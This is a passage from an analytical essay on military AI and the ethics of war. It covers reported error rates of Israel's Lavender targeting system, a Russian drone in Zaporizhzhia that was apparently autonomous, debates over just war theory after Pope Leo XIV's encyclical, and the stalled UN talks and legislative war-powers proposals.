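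At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 of those people were on the list by mistake. Neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone it marked.

The error rate also leaves out most of the potential harm. Fortune (2024) reports the officers' claim that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. Under that rule, a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill far more civilians than a strike on a misidentified man who lived alone.

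The 10% figure came from a random sample of Lavender's results. Ynetnews reports that the army approved extensive use of the system after intelligence staff checked the sample and found it 90% accurate. Random sampling is sound, but the accuracy figure depends on whom the checkers counted as militants. According to Fortune, the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the checkers also counted such workers as militants, they would not have recorded an error when Lavender marked one.

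The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must check each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's earlier claim that the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings to attack, helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

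The denial about prediction is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technique.

The rest of the disagreement may arise because, as Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?*, the IDF describes how its officers should use the tools, while the anonymous officers describe how they really used them. By the IDF's own count, the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target.

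Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, that readers should treat anonymous sources with caution, and that such technology can reduce harm to civilians. The first point undermines Elliott's arithmetic about lawyers, but it doesn't justify a 20-second check by an analyst. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, and doubted that all the targets were active rocket sites.

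Later research has not settled the matter. In a June 2026 paper, Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war, but they rely partly on the same journalism. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, and that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

### How a target list grows

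The Lieber Institute article describes how AI can expand what an army treats as a target. Software can search for associations that analysts would not have time to look for, such as a vehicle that moves in an unusual way or a building that houses both civilians and suspected militants. Each such vehicle or building becomes a candidate for attack. The article concludes that this produces more targets without necessarily making targeting more accurate.

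Scoring systems make it easy to lengthen a target list, because officers can lower the score that makes someone a target. Suppose 95% of people who score 90 or more belong to an armed group, compared with 70% of those who score from 75 to 89 and 40% of those who score from 60 to 74.

| Lowest score that makes someone a target | People marked | Marked wrongly | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
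| 75 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 18% |
| 60 | 40,000 | 15,500 | 39% |

The software is the same in all three rows, but its error rate depends on how many targets the army wants, so a test at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at another. The newspapers' sources alleged that Unit 8200 adjusted Lavender's settings in the first weeks of the Gaza war to widen the search.

Israeli leaders wanted more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Deaths per target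 would have had to fall by more than half to keep total deaths at the 2014 level. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, including fighters and people killed in ground operations.

Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The cabinet story partly undermines that claim, because Netanyahu reportedly told the general "I don't care about targets" and demanded that the air force bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily without a target list.

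Ben Daniel is more convincing on how the list made the bombing look lawful. Officers could approve each strike separately, and nobody had to add up the civilian deaths. If the rules allow 15 civilian deaths per strike, 1,000 strikes could kill 15,000 civilians without any officer exceeding the limit.

Armies can also add whole categories of target. Human Rights Watch cites media reports in which intelligence analysts said the Gospel's lists included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. A more accurate bomb does not make such a building a legitimate target.

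Armed forces can limit the number of strikes by asking whether a lawful attack is worth making. Summers explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) that British armed forces give this question to a policy adviser, while a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or lose the cooperation of local people. The policy adviser has to use judgement because there is no fixed rule, so this question is an obvious one to skip when software proposes dozens of targets an hour.

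### What happened in Zaporizhzhia?

People approved the targets in Gaza, but software reportedly made the final choice for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The fullest account comes from the New York Times and is summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Operators had sent the drone, a Molniya, to a particular petrol station. Its software was supposed to pick a target on the last stretch, and its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

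Ukrainian investigators inferred from three kinds of evidence that no one was flying it:

1. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. This rules out a pilot steering by radio, but a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable would be silent too, and so would one flying to preset coordinates.
2. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which can run image-recognition software and cost a few hundred dollars. Their maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model from photographs.
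3. The computer's memory was not encrypted. Experts found images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

The code is the best evidence, because a drone that only follows a pilot's commands or flies to preset coordinates doesn't need it. Still, all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones with the Nvidia module inside, but their article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. The code also doesn't prove that the software had already chosen a tank when the drone crashed. The drone was likely autonomous, but nobody independent of Ukraine has confirmed it.

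*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites experts who believe that, if the drone was fully autonomous, the three Ukrainians it killed were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Ukraine's swarm near Bakhmut had reportedly killed combatants two years earlier.

The attack was imprecise, but a single crash gives no error rate, so it doesn't show that autonomous drones are less accurate than others. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, but there is no public count of how many flew or what they hit. The reported fault was in navigation, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone. A drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people, because it would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station.

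### Which data would show the net effect?

To measure the effect of AI on civilians, researchers would need to know how an army found each target, how long someone reviewed it, how many deaths the planners expected and how many people actually died. They would also need to know which targets reviewers rejected, because if reviewers reject almost none, the review is probably a formality.

Researchers would need a comparison to isolate the software's effect, because an army that adopts targeting software in the middle of a major war will carry out more strikes anyway. They could compare two similar regional commands if one received the software in March and the other in September. Suppose that over the summer the first command's strikes doubled and its civilian deaths per strike fell by 30%, while neither figure changed in the second. The software would then have raised total civilian deaths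 in the first command by 40%.

Armies rarely release such records. One good reason is that an enemy who knows what the software looks for can avoid showing those signs or fake them to mislead the attacker. Less respectable reasons are that the records could become evidence in war crimes trials and might contradict a government's claim that its strikes are precise.

Outsiders therefore have only partial evidence. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli military used its tools. Some of the group's best material was data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking civilians and predicting how many an attack would harm, and its population figures matched a census about ten years old. If planners used such figures, even their own estimates of harm per strike may have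 been wrong.

An army could publish how many strikes it made each month, how many proposed targets it rejected and how many civilian deaths it confirmed, without revealing how its software works. With figures from before and after it adopted the software, outsiders could at least see whether strikes had grown faster than deaths per strike had fallen.

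## Must just war theory change?

Better data might one day show how many strikes AI has added and how many civilians those strikes have killed, but it can't settle whether it is wrong to build a weapon that tempts leaders to fight, or whether just war theory, which theologians developed for armies with swords, can deal with that temptation.

### Is it wrong to make war easier?

Critics of autonomous weapons have based this moral objection on two rules of jus ad bellum. Those who appeal to proportionality argue that the weapons reduce losses in war for the side that owns them, so more wars will seem worth fighting. Those who appeal to last resort argue that leaders will attack before they have tried the alternatives. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that leaders fear soldiers coming home in body bags, so fewer body bags give them fewer reasons not to start a war.

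The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2008, which *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) quotes at length. Democratic leaders who want a war may have to win over citizens who oppose it, and much of their propaganda is about how many of the country's own people will die. Governments have therefore learned to prefer relatively safe ways of fighting and to invest in technology that makes them safer still. Asaro feared that robot soldiers would "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war".

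That would be wrong even if leaders went to war only as a last resort, because a government might exhaust every peaceful option and still mislead its citizens about the war that follows. The public opinion experiments only partly support Asaro's fear, because Americans approved of attacks on militants almost as readily when the plan put troops at risk.

Blanchard and Taddeo, whose research the British Ministry of Defence sponsored, reject both objections. They reply that a war that begins before diplomacy has had a fair chance violates the principle of last resort, whatever weapons the army uses, and that leaders are at fault if robots tempt them to break the rule.

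They object to the argument from proportionality on several grounds. Nobody can reliably forecast the harm of one war, let alone of later wars not yet imagined. The harms also have no common unit, so the lives an accurate weapon may save can't be weighed against the violation of human dignity that some philosophers see in letting an algorithm decide who dies. Supporters and opponents of the weapons both confuse a weapon's precision, such as a small blast radius, with proportionality, which depends on the purpose and effects of a whole war. New weapons also change what people understand by war, so counting wars before and after their arrival compares unlike things. Anyone who fears a rush to war should therefore first say what they mean by war.

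They conclude that jus ad bellum is the wrong tool for judging autonomous weapons, but not that the weapons are acceptable or that the critics' predictions are false.

Their reply about last resort is right but incomplete. Someone who hands car keys to a drunk friend has done wrong, even though the friend is to blame for the crash. A government that builds weapons it expects its successors to misuse is in a similar position. The complaint about counting wars seems overstated, because investigators can count the dead whether or not anyone calls the strikes a war. Uncertainty about the future also affects both sides, because a defence ministry that buys autonomous weapons is relying on a forecast that they will save more lives than they take.

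I think the objection fits jus ad bellum badly because its tests of proportionality and last resort apply to a government deciding whether to fight a particular war. The critics object to an earlier decision, to build or buy the weapons, which a government may make with no particular enemy in mind.

### What easier war is good for

Weapons that make every war easier also make justified wars easier. In April 1994 Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and other governments did little while extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of people. Those governments might have done more if they could have acted without risking soldiers. But many of the killers used machetes at roadblocks and in villages, and armed drones could hardly have protected families from their neighbours.

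NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 came closer to a low-risk rescue. Its aircraft bombed from high altitude to protect their crews, and no NATO pilot died in combat. Blanchard and Taddeo cite the philosopher Michael Walzer's objection that this way of fighting shifted too much of the danger to civilians. Other critics argued that the war was not yet a last resort.

If wars become easier to fight, leaders would start some over matters they used to leave alone. Some of these wars would be to rescue foreigners, which seldom wins elections, but others would be punitive raids or fights over minor disputes. Commonweal argues that the lower the barrier to war, the less just the war is likely to be. That would be true if strong states had many more minor disputes than chances to stop a massacre, which is plausible but unproven.

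Even then, a count of wars could mislead. Suppose new weapons lead a government to fight one war of rescue that saves 50,000 people and ten petty wars that kill 3,000 each. Ten of the eleven wars are unjust, yet the weapons save more people than they kill. The families of the 30,000 dead would reasonably reject the net saving of lives as an excuse for the unjust wars.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones on different grounds in 2010. He argued that a commander pursuing a good aim must not expose soldiers to deadly risks that a safer method would avoid. An army with a bomb-disposal robot shouldn't send a person to cut the wires, and by the same reasoning it should send a drone wherever a drone would do the job as well as a crewed aircraft. Strawser said this duty lapses if the safer method is unjust or makes the world worse. He was defending remotely piloted drones, not weapons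 that choose their own targets.

His argument is strong against anyone who wants soldiers to keep facing danger so that politicians stay cautious, because some of those soldiers would die in a justified war to discourage an unjustified one. But the duty falls on a commander in a war that has already begun, and it doesn't oblige a government to buy weapons that will make the next war tempting. The critics' worry also still counts under the condition about making the world worse. If safer weapons remove one restraint on leaders, a government can strengthen another, such as the need for a vote, without putting anyone in danger.

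### Outdated, sound or in need of repair?

Pope Leo XIV gave the most radical answer in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) published on 25 May 2026. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes paragraph 192, in which Leo called just war theory "now outdated". He complained that people had too often used it to justify any kind of war, and wrote that humanity has better tools in dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

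The same sentence preserves "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so Leo does not ask a country under attack to surrender. Read strictly, the phrase covers driving out an invader. It would exclude wars of punishment, which Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who founded the Christian just war tradition, allowed. It is less clear whether the phrase covers rescuing a foreign population.

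A strict reading of self-defence matters especially for AI. Leo warns in paragraph 198 that AI lowers the threshold for violence and turns defence into "threat prediction", and bombing a neighbour because software predicts an attack is hardly self-defence in the strictest sense.

Leo was writing while American politicians were using the theory against him. He had said that God is never on the side of those who "today launch bombs". Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded by citing just war theory, though America (2026), a Catholic magazine, found that they ignored its principles. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, a close ally of the pope, told Reuters that Leo was concerned about how world leaders had used the theory to justify going to war, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

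Catholic writers disagree about how much Leo has changed just war theory. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* describes Leo, himself an Augustinian, as stepping away from Augustine. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* concludes that the theory, including its account of legitimate self-defence, needs re-examination. In The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), the theologian Tobias Winright and four co-authors point out that calling the theory outdated does not settle when self-defence permits armed force.

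Their point is hard to dispute. If a neighbour seizes a village, a government still has to decide who may order a counterattack, whether to try talks first and how many deaths retaking the village would justify. Its answers will be judgements about authority, last resort and proportionality, whatever it calls them. The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, already presents its criteria as conditions for "legitimate defense by military force". The gap between the encyclical and the older doctrine may therefore be smaller than the word "outdated" suggests.

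Defenders of the theory reply that its abuse doesn't refute it. In *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order* (2026), a lecture published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Charles Stimson compares false claims of justice to counterfeit money, which is a reason to enforce standards, not to abolish money. Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army officer, makes the same case in *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (2026), published in The Washington Stand. He accepts Leo's warnings about AI but sees each as a reason to apply the criteria more strictly. For example, he argues that faster decisions make last resort more important, and that the risk of runaway escalation does the same for proportionality. Albert, who is Catholic and studies security, also doubts that the theory is outdated, and wants armed forces to keep developing AI, but with much stronger guardrails.

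None of this explains who will make leaders apply the criteria. Maginnis points to the 2026 war on Iran, when Christians asked whether the attack was a last resort, given that Omani mediators reported a deal was still within reach, and whether the president could act without a new vote in Congress. Maginnis takes their questions as proof that the doctrine works. The doctrine gave critics a way to judge the war but didn't prevent it. If AI makes leaders less willing to respect the criteria, urging leaders to apply them more strictly will achieve little. Leo's appeal to forgiveness has the same weakness.

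The August article in Foreign Policy argues that people should rethink just war theory without scrapping it. In practice this is close to Stimson's position. He wants AI systems to be explainable enough for people to review, and commanders to be able to abort an attack. Thomas Aquinas, who set out the classic conditions in the thirteenth century, had no such requirements. Stimson regards these requirements as applications of the old doctrine, but someone else could call them adaptations.

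One way to tell the difference is to imagine a government that satisfies a criterion fully and in good faith. If the harm that critics fear from AI could still occur, the criterion has a gap, and a new principle may be necessary. Otherwise, the harm requires a violation, and applying the existing criterion better is enough. New weapons have exposed gaps before. Walzer wrote in 1977 that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war", because they left no way to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Filler, by contrast, thinks the dilemmas of military AI are "not wholly new".

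### Who may start a war?

Augustine reserved the power to declare war for the supreme authority, and Aquinas for the ruler responsible for the common good. Automated self-defence challenges this rule most clearly, because it could start a war before any minister has considered it. The government would have approved only a general instruction, perhaps years earlier, without knowing the particular enemy, the damage or the state of any negotiations.

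A parliament may also let ministers repel an invasion without waiting for a vote, but ministers can look at the facts before they act. Software that can't weigh those facts can't take over a decision that belongs to someone responsible for the common good. So the existing criterion already rules out automatic war, and Stimson applies it this way when he says no AI should decide whether to begin hostilities.

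A president who approves an AI system's recommendation after ten minutes presents a harder case. The right person has decided, but with hardly any judgement. The requirement of legitimate authority covers who decides but not how carefully, which leaves a gap. The Catechism partly fills it by requiring "rigorous consideration" of its conditions. Other versions of the theory could add that whoever authorises a war must have had enough time and information to reject the advice. Earlier writers had less need to spell this out, because armies took weeks to assemble.

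Maginnis argues that legitimate authority also matters more because autonomous systems obscure accountability. But the accountability problem is mostly about who answers for a particular strike. A parliament could vote for a war after a thorough debate and still be unable to find out a year later why a drone hit a school.

### When have leaders tried enough?

On a reading that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, the principle of last resort requires a considered judgement about whether an alternative has a good chance of avoiding war. Leaders don't have to try everything, since they could always hold another conference. AI can affect the judgement about alternatives without changing the rule.

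If AI made war less terrible for everyone, leaders applying the last-resort criterion would have somewhat less reason to spend months on unpromising talks while an aggressor went on killing. Weapons that protect only one side's soldiers don't justify ending talks sooner in the same way, because the deaths of foreign civilians and conscripts count too. A president who abandons talks because few Americans will die is misapplying the criterion. Stimson warns that last resort becomes "less restraining" when autonomous weapons make force easier to use. That is a reasonable prediction about leaders, but it doesn't show a gap in the criterion. Theorists could help by stating more plainly whose deaths count.

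Smaller uses of force expose a gap in just war theory, because a single drone strike may fall short of war. Some theorists have developed a separate set of rules for such cases, called jus ad vim. Neil Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, discusses one of these rules, the political theorist Daniel Brunstetter's presumption against escalation, which says that leaders should not order a limited strike that is likely to grow into open war. Renic finds the rule valuable but sympathises with critics who fear that separate standards for small strikes will permit violence that jus ad bellum would forbid.

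Cheap weapons also make strikes easy to repeat, and the risks add up. Suppose each strike has a 2% chance of setting off a war, independently of the others. A government might reasonably call any one strike unlikely to escalate, but the chance of war is about 18% after ten strikes and about 87% after 100. The presumption against escalation therefore has to apply to the whole campaign, including strikes that leaders can expect to order later.

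### Does safer war become more proportionate?

Soldiers' lives count in proportionality, so a weapon that saves them can make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of fighting a war to save 5,000 people from a massacre.

| Way of fighting | Rescuer's soldiers killed | Other people killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
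| Machines, with the same care for civilians | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Machines, bombing from a safer distance | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

On a simple count of deaths, the war is proportionate only in the second row. Machines rightly make it permissible there because they prevent 2,400 deaths, so making war easier is not a moral defect in this case. Real judgements involve more than counting, since the deaths of the people carrying out the massacre, for instance, may count for less than those of bystanders.

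In the third row the rescuer's soldiers are just as safe, but keeping them safe harms other people. Blanchard and Taddeo draw on the historian Lawrence Freedman's account of the 1990s, when Western planners began to imagine quick wars with few casualties. The planners first believed that their own side's losses could be negligible, then that they ought to be, which led to the high-altitude bombing over Kosovo. A leader who looks only at the soldiers' column would see no difference between the second and third rows. The criterion already requires leaders to look at the total, so they need to apply it better rather than replace it.

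The total should also include foreseeable harm after the war. If a government knows that using a new weapon will lead its rivals to copy it, the harm expected from those copies counts against the war. Blanchard and Taddeo are right that nobody can put a reliable number on such effects, but leaders can still give weight to a danger they can't measure. They already do so when they claim that a war will deter future aggressors.

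### What would count as success?

The requirement of a reasonable prospect of success forbids wars that would ruin lives for nothing. Renic observes that this criterion seems especially well suited to AI because it depends on probabilities. Unlike software, people can desire revenge, and they have a poor record of estimating the probabilities of war. Leaders throughout history have expected wars to be quicker and easier than they were, and in February 2022 many Russian and Western experts thought that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine.

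Renic still expects AI to make these judgements worse. Some reasons are technical, such as biased data and language models that invent facts. A deeper reason is that wars have no common scale of success. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, regaining the land it has lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent country. A system trained on past "victories" would learn from wars with very different aims. Morale and luck are also hard to measure. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and badly underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting.

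The 2011 war in Libya shows how a correct forecast can mislead. A good system would have correctly predicted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country then fell apart. Renic argues that leaders should judge success by whether a war is likely to bring a just peace. If the chance of toppling a regime is 95%, and the chance that a decent government then follows is 30%, the chance of achieving both is below 29%. A leader who sees only the first figure will think the war easily meets the criterion.

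Renic's point about past wars also applies to human experts, who learn from the same history. It is a reason to give AI forecasts limited weight, but not to ignore them. Software might be quite good at estimating how long an army's ammunition will last, for example. A forecast of defeat also deserves more attention than a forecast of victory, because an army can't secure the peace it fought for if it loses, and may not secure it even if it wins.

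Just war theory needs no new principle, because the classical conditions in Glavcom's summary already include a real prospect of a just peace. Leaders would apply this condition better if they defined success before consulting the software. Renic also recommends keeping some deliberate inefficiency in the process, so that people have time to argue about politics, law and morality. He warns of "action bias", the tendency that makes goalkeepers dive for a penalty when they might do better to stand still. A system that lists ten ways to strike could encourage the same bias in a cabinet. Its designers could reduce this effect by always including the option of doing nothing, with its likely consequences.

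This criterion can't restrain a strong state that would easily defeat a weak one and might even secure a stable peace on its own terms. Just cause, last resort and proportionality would have to restrain it instead.

### Are present choices leading to a more violent future?

In an essay for Ethics & International Affairs on 28 September 2026, Elke Schwarz objects that discussion of "responsible AI" centres on whether systems comply with the law, although a lawful system can still be unethical. "Responsibility" comes from Latin words for pledging something in return, and Schwarz takes it to describe a relationship between people, in which those harmed by a weapon count as human beings and not as data. Schwarz thinks the better question is whether present choices are likely to "propel us into a more violent future".

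Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, had already argued that ethics was disappearing as AI became basic infrastructure for armed forces. An interview with Schwarz for the Carnegie Council suggests one way this could lead to more violence. According to its introduction, the new military technology industry relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons. If so, companies lose a valuable testing ground when a war ends, but this doesn't show that they have prolonged one.

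The existing criteria cover part of Schwarz's question. A government that kept a war going to test its drones would lack right intention, because it would not be fighting for peace. But a ministry that orders 100,000 autonomous drones in peacetime isn't starting a war, so the criteria of just cause and last resort don't apply. It could respect every criterion in good faith and still leave its successors more ready to fight.

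This is the largest gap, and applying jus ad bellum better can't close it. Closing it requires a principle about preparing for war, a subject that some philosophers call jus ante bellum. Because that principle would apply when a government chooses its weapons, it would also cover the objection that Blanchard and Taddeo could not fit into jus ad bellum.

Schwarz's question can't replace the older criteria, however, because a ruthless government could answer it in its own favour. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke held that the greatest kindness in war is to end it quickly. A modern government might claim that crushing a rival now will prevent decades of violence. Walzer replied to Moltke that breaking the rules may shorten a war, but only if the other side can't break them too. Last resort and proportionality would still forbid the crushing attack, whatever its promised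 benefits.

Schwarz's question also requires comparing the risks of having a weapon with the risks of going without it, because a country without the weapon may invite an attack. Two rivals could each conclude that being the only one without it would be dangerous. Both would then buy it, and both might end up less safe than if neither had. A government can therefore ask the question honestly and still join an arms race unless its rival is willing to ask it too.

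A ministry can still use the question to choose between weapons. With the same money, it might buy interceptors to protect its cities or long-range drones that find their own targets. Interceptors can also embolden a government, but officials can compare the two purchases without predicting any particular war. They can consider how threatening each would look to a neighbour, how much each would reward striking first, and how easily a later government could use it abroad without a vote.

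## Which rules would address the risk?

Rules can reduce this risk only if they make war harder to start or easier to stop. Most proposals on military AI concern how armed forces choose targets, so a state could follow all of them and still go to war more readily than before.

### A human decision to kill

The August Foreign Policy article would have a human make the final decision on lethal force. That could save many lives, but its effect depends on who makes the decision and when. If a president orders a bombing campaign and an officer later decides whether to attack a particular truck, the officer can spare the people in it but can't call off the campaign. The rule doesn't change the president's reasons for ordering the campaign, including the low risk to the country's own soldiers. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan even though humans approved them.

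The rule that machines may not kill without a person's approval would affect the threshold for using force in two situations. The first is a dispute with an opponent that can jam radio links, because a drone that needs approval can't attack once it loses contact. The second is automated self-defence, where the rule makes a country less likely to end up at war before any minister has considered the decision. The rule would barely affect the decision to raid a militia that has no jammers.

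### What the UN and the Red Cross want

On 25 August 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed an appeal they first made in 2023. They urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at once. They asked for a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* points out.

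Near the end, they warn against designing weapons that "make it easier to wage war". This is the August article's central concern, but the rest of the appeal is about protecting civilians, keeping human control and holding people accountable. At the press briefing, recorded in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, Laurent Gisel, who leads the Red Cross's work on weapons law, gave a practical reason for such rules. After someone activates an autonomous weapon, an enemy soldier may surrender or a civilian may enter the area, and the weapon may not detect the change.

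In October Gisel told the news site 404 Media that the Red Cross's lawyers think humanitarian law already covers every weapon, old or new, but want states to prohibit some categories of autonomous weapon and restrict others (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*). Gisel also wants specific limits on decision-support systems that displace people from the decision to attack. A treaty along these lines would restrain war mostly by keeping some weapons off the battlefield, and states could still fight with remotely piloted drones.

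### How the talks ended in November

States negotiate on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts adopted a non-binding report on lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", is apt. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting. The automatic transcript of that meeting is titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). The experts agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human judgement and control,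 and on measures to reduce risks and assign responsibility, and they confirmed that humanitarian law applies. All these points concern the conduct of war.

Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how people should exercise control in practice. Without such guidance, a government could argue that an officer who approves a target in five seconds has exercised control.

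Russia told the meeting that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States praised the agreed text on human judgement. It proposed several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges between states about their practice, but did not call for treaty negotiations. Its support for voluntary rules has also weakened. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the United States was among more than 60 countries that endorsed a declaration on military AI in Seoul in 2024. It refused to sign the next one, in Spain, as did China and Russia. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

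China's position is the hardest to determine. At the September meeting it supported developing new rules within the convention and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Hiebert describes its policy as deliberately ambiguous, saying China occasionally supports some kind of ban while its army automates as much as it can. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a General Assembly text on these weapons. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. The text, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), called on the convention's parties to finish the experts' work "with a view to future negotiation". In the official version, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly welcomed the experts' draft as "a significant milestone".

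In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, including 66 of the convention's parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups. Those 66 were just over half of the parties, but consensus requires all of them.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed a mandate to negotiate, but the review conference ended on 21 November without one. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to do so, and the instrument's legal status remains open. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia. Activists also blamed the United States, according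 to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Lex International, which funds campaigning on the issue, had earlier also named India and Israel as main opponents, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

Willing states could stay in the convention and negotiate a separate treaty, as many did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against splitting the talks. A separate treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or China, and its members might leave when they felt threatened. Several of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty for that reason.

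### Votes on uncrewed operations

If weapons that keep a country's own soldiers safe let leaders fight without public attention, a compulsory vote in the legislature can restore some of that attention. Ministers have to explain in public what the operation is for and how it will end, and legislators have to take a position that voters can hold against them.

Germany requires something close to this. Under a 2005 law, the Bundestag must approve a deployment abroad if soldiers are likely to take part in armed operations. It can later withdraw its approval, and in an emergency ministers may act first and seek approval afterwards. The law applies when soldiers are involved in fighting, whether or not they are in danger, so it suits drones better than the American law does. Lawyers could still dispute whether a drone pilot who never leaves Germany is deployed abroad.

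In the United States, the arguments over Libya in 2011 and the Caribbean boats in 2025 depended on the meaning of "hostilities", which the War Powers Resolution does not define. In 2021 the senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to define it as any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including force used remotely. The bill would also have cut the time a president can continue hostilities without Congress's approval from 60 days to 20. Congress did not pass it.

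The shorter limit matters more as wars get faster. The most violent phase of the war on Iran lasted 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April, so it ended before a 60-day limit would have expired. A 20-day limit would have expired on about 20 March. Only a vote beforehand could have stopped the opening strikes.

Votes can also make a war easier to stop, depending on what happens if legislators do nothing. Congress can pass a resolution to end a war, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep the war going. If the war had to end unless both chambers approved it, the president would need a majority in each to continue it.

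The main objection is that legislators may approve too much. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks, with one member voting against. Presidents have relied on that law ever since to justify strikes in countries it doesn't mention, including strikes on groups that didn't exist in 2001. An approval would restrain leaders better if it named the enemy and the country and expired after a year or so. Even with those limits, Congress might well have approved the war on Iran, since it rejected nine measures to end it.

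### Publishing strikes and deaths

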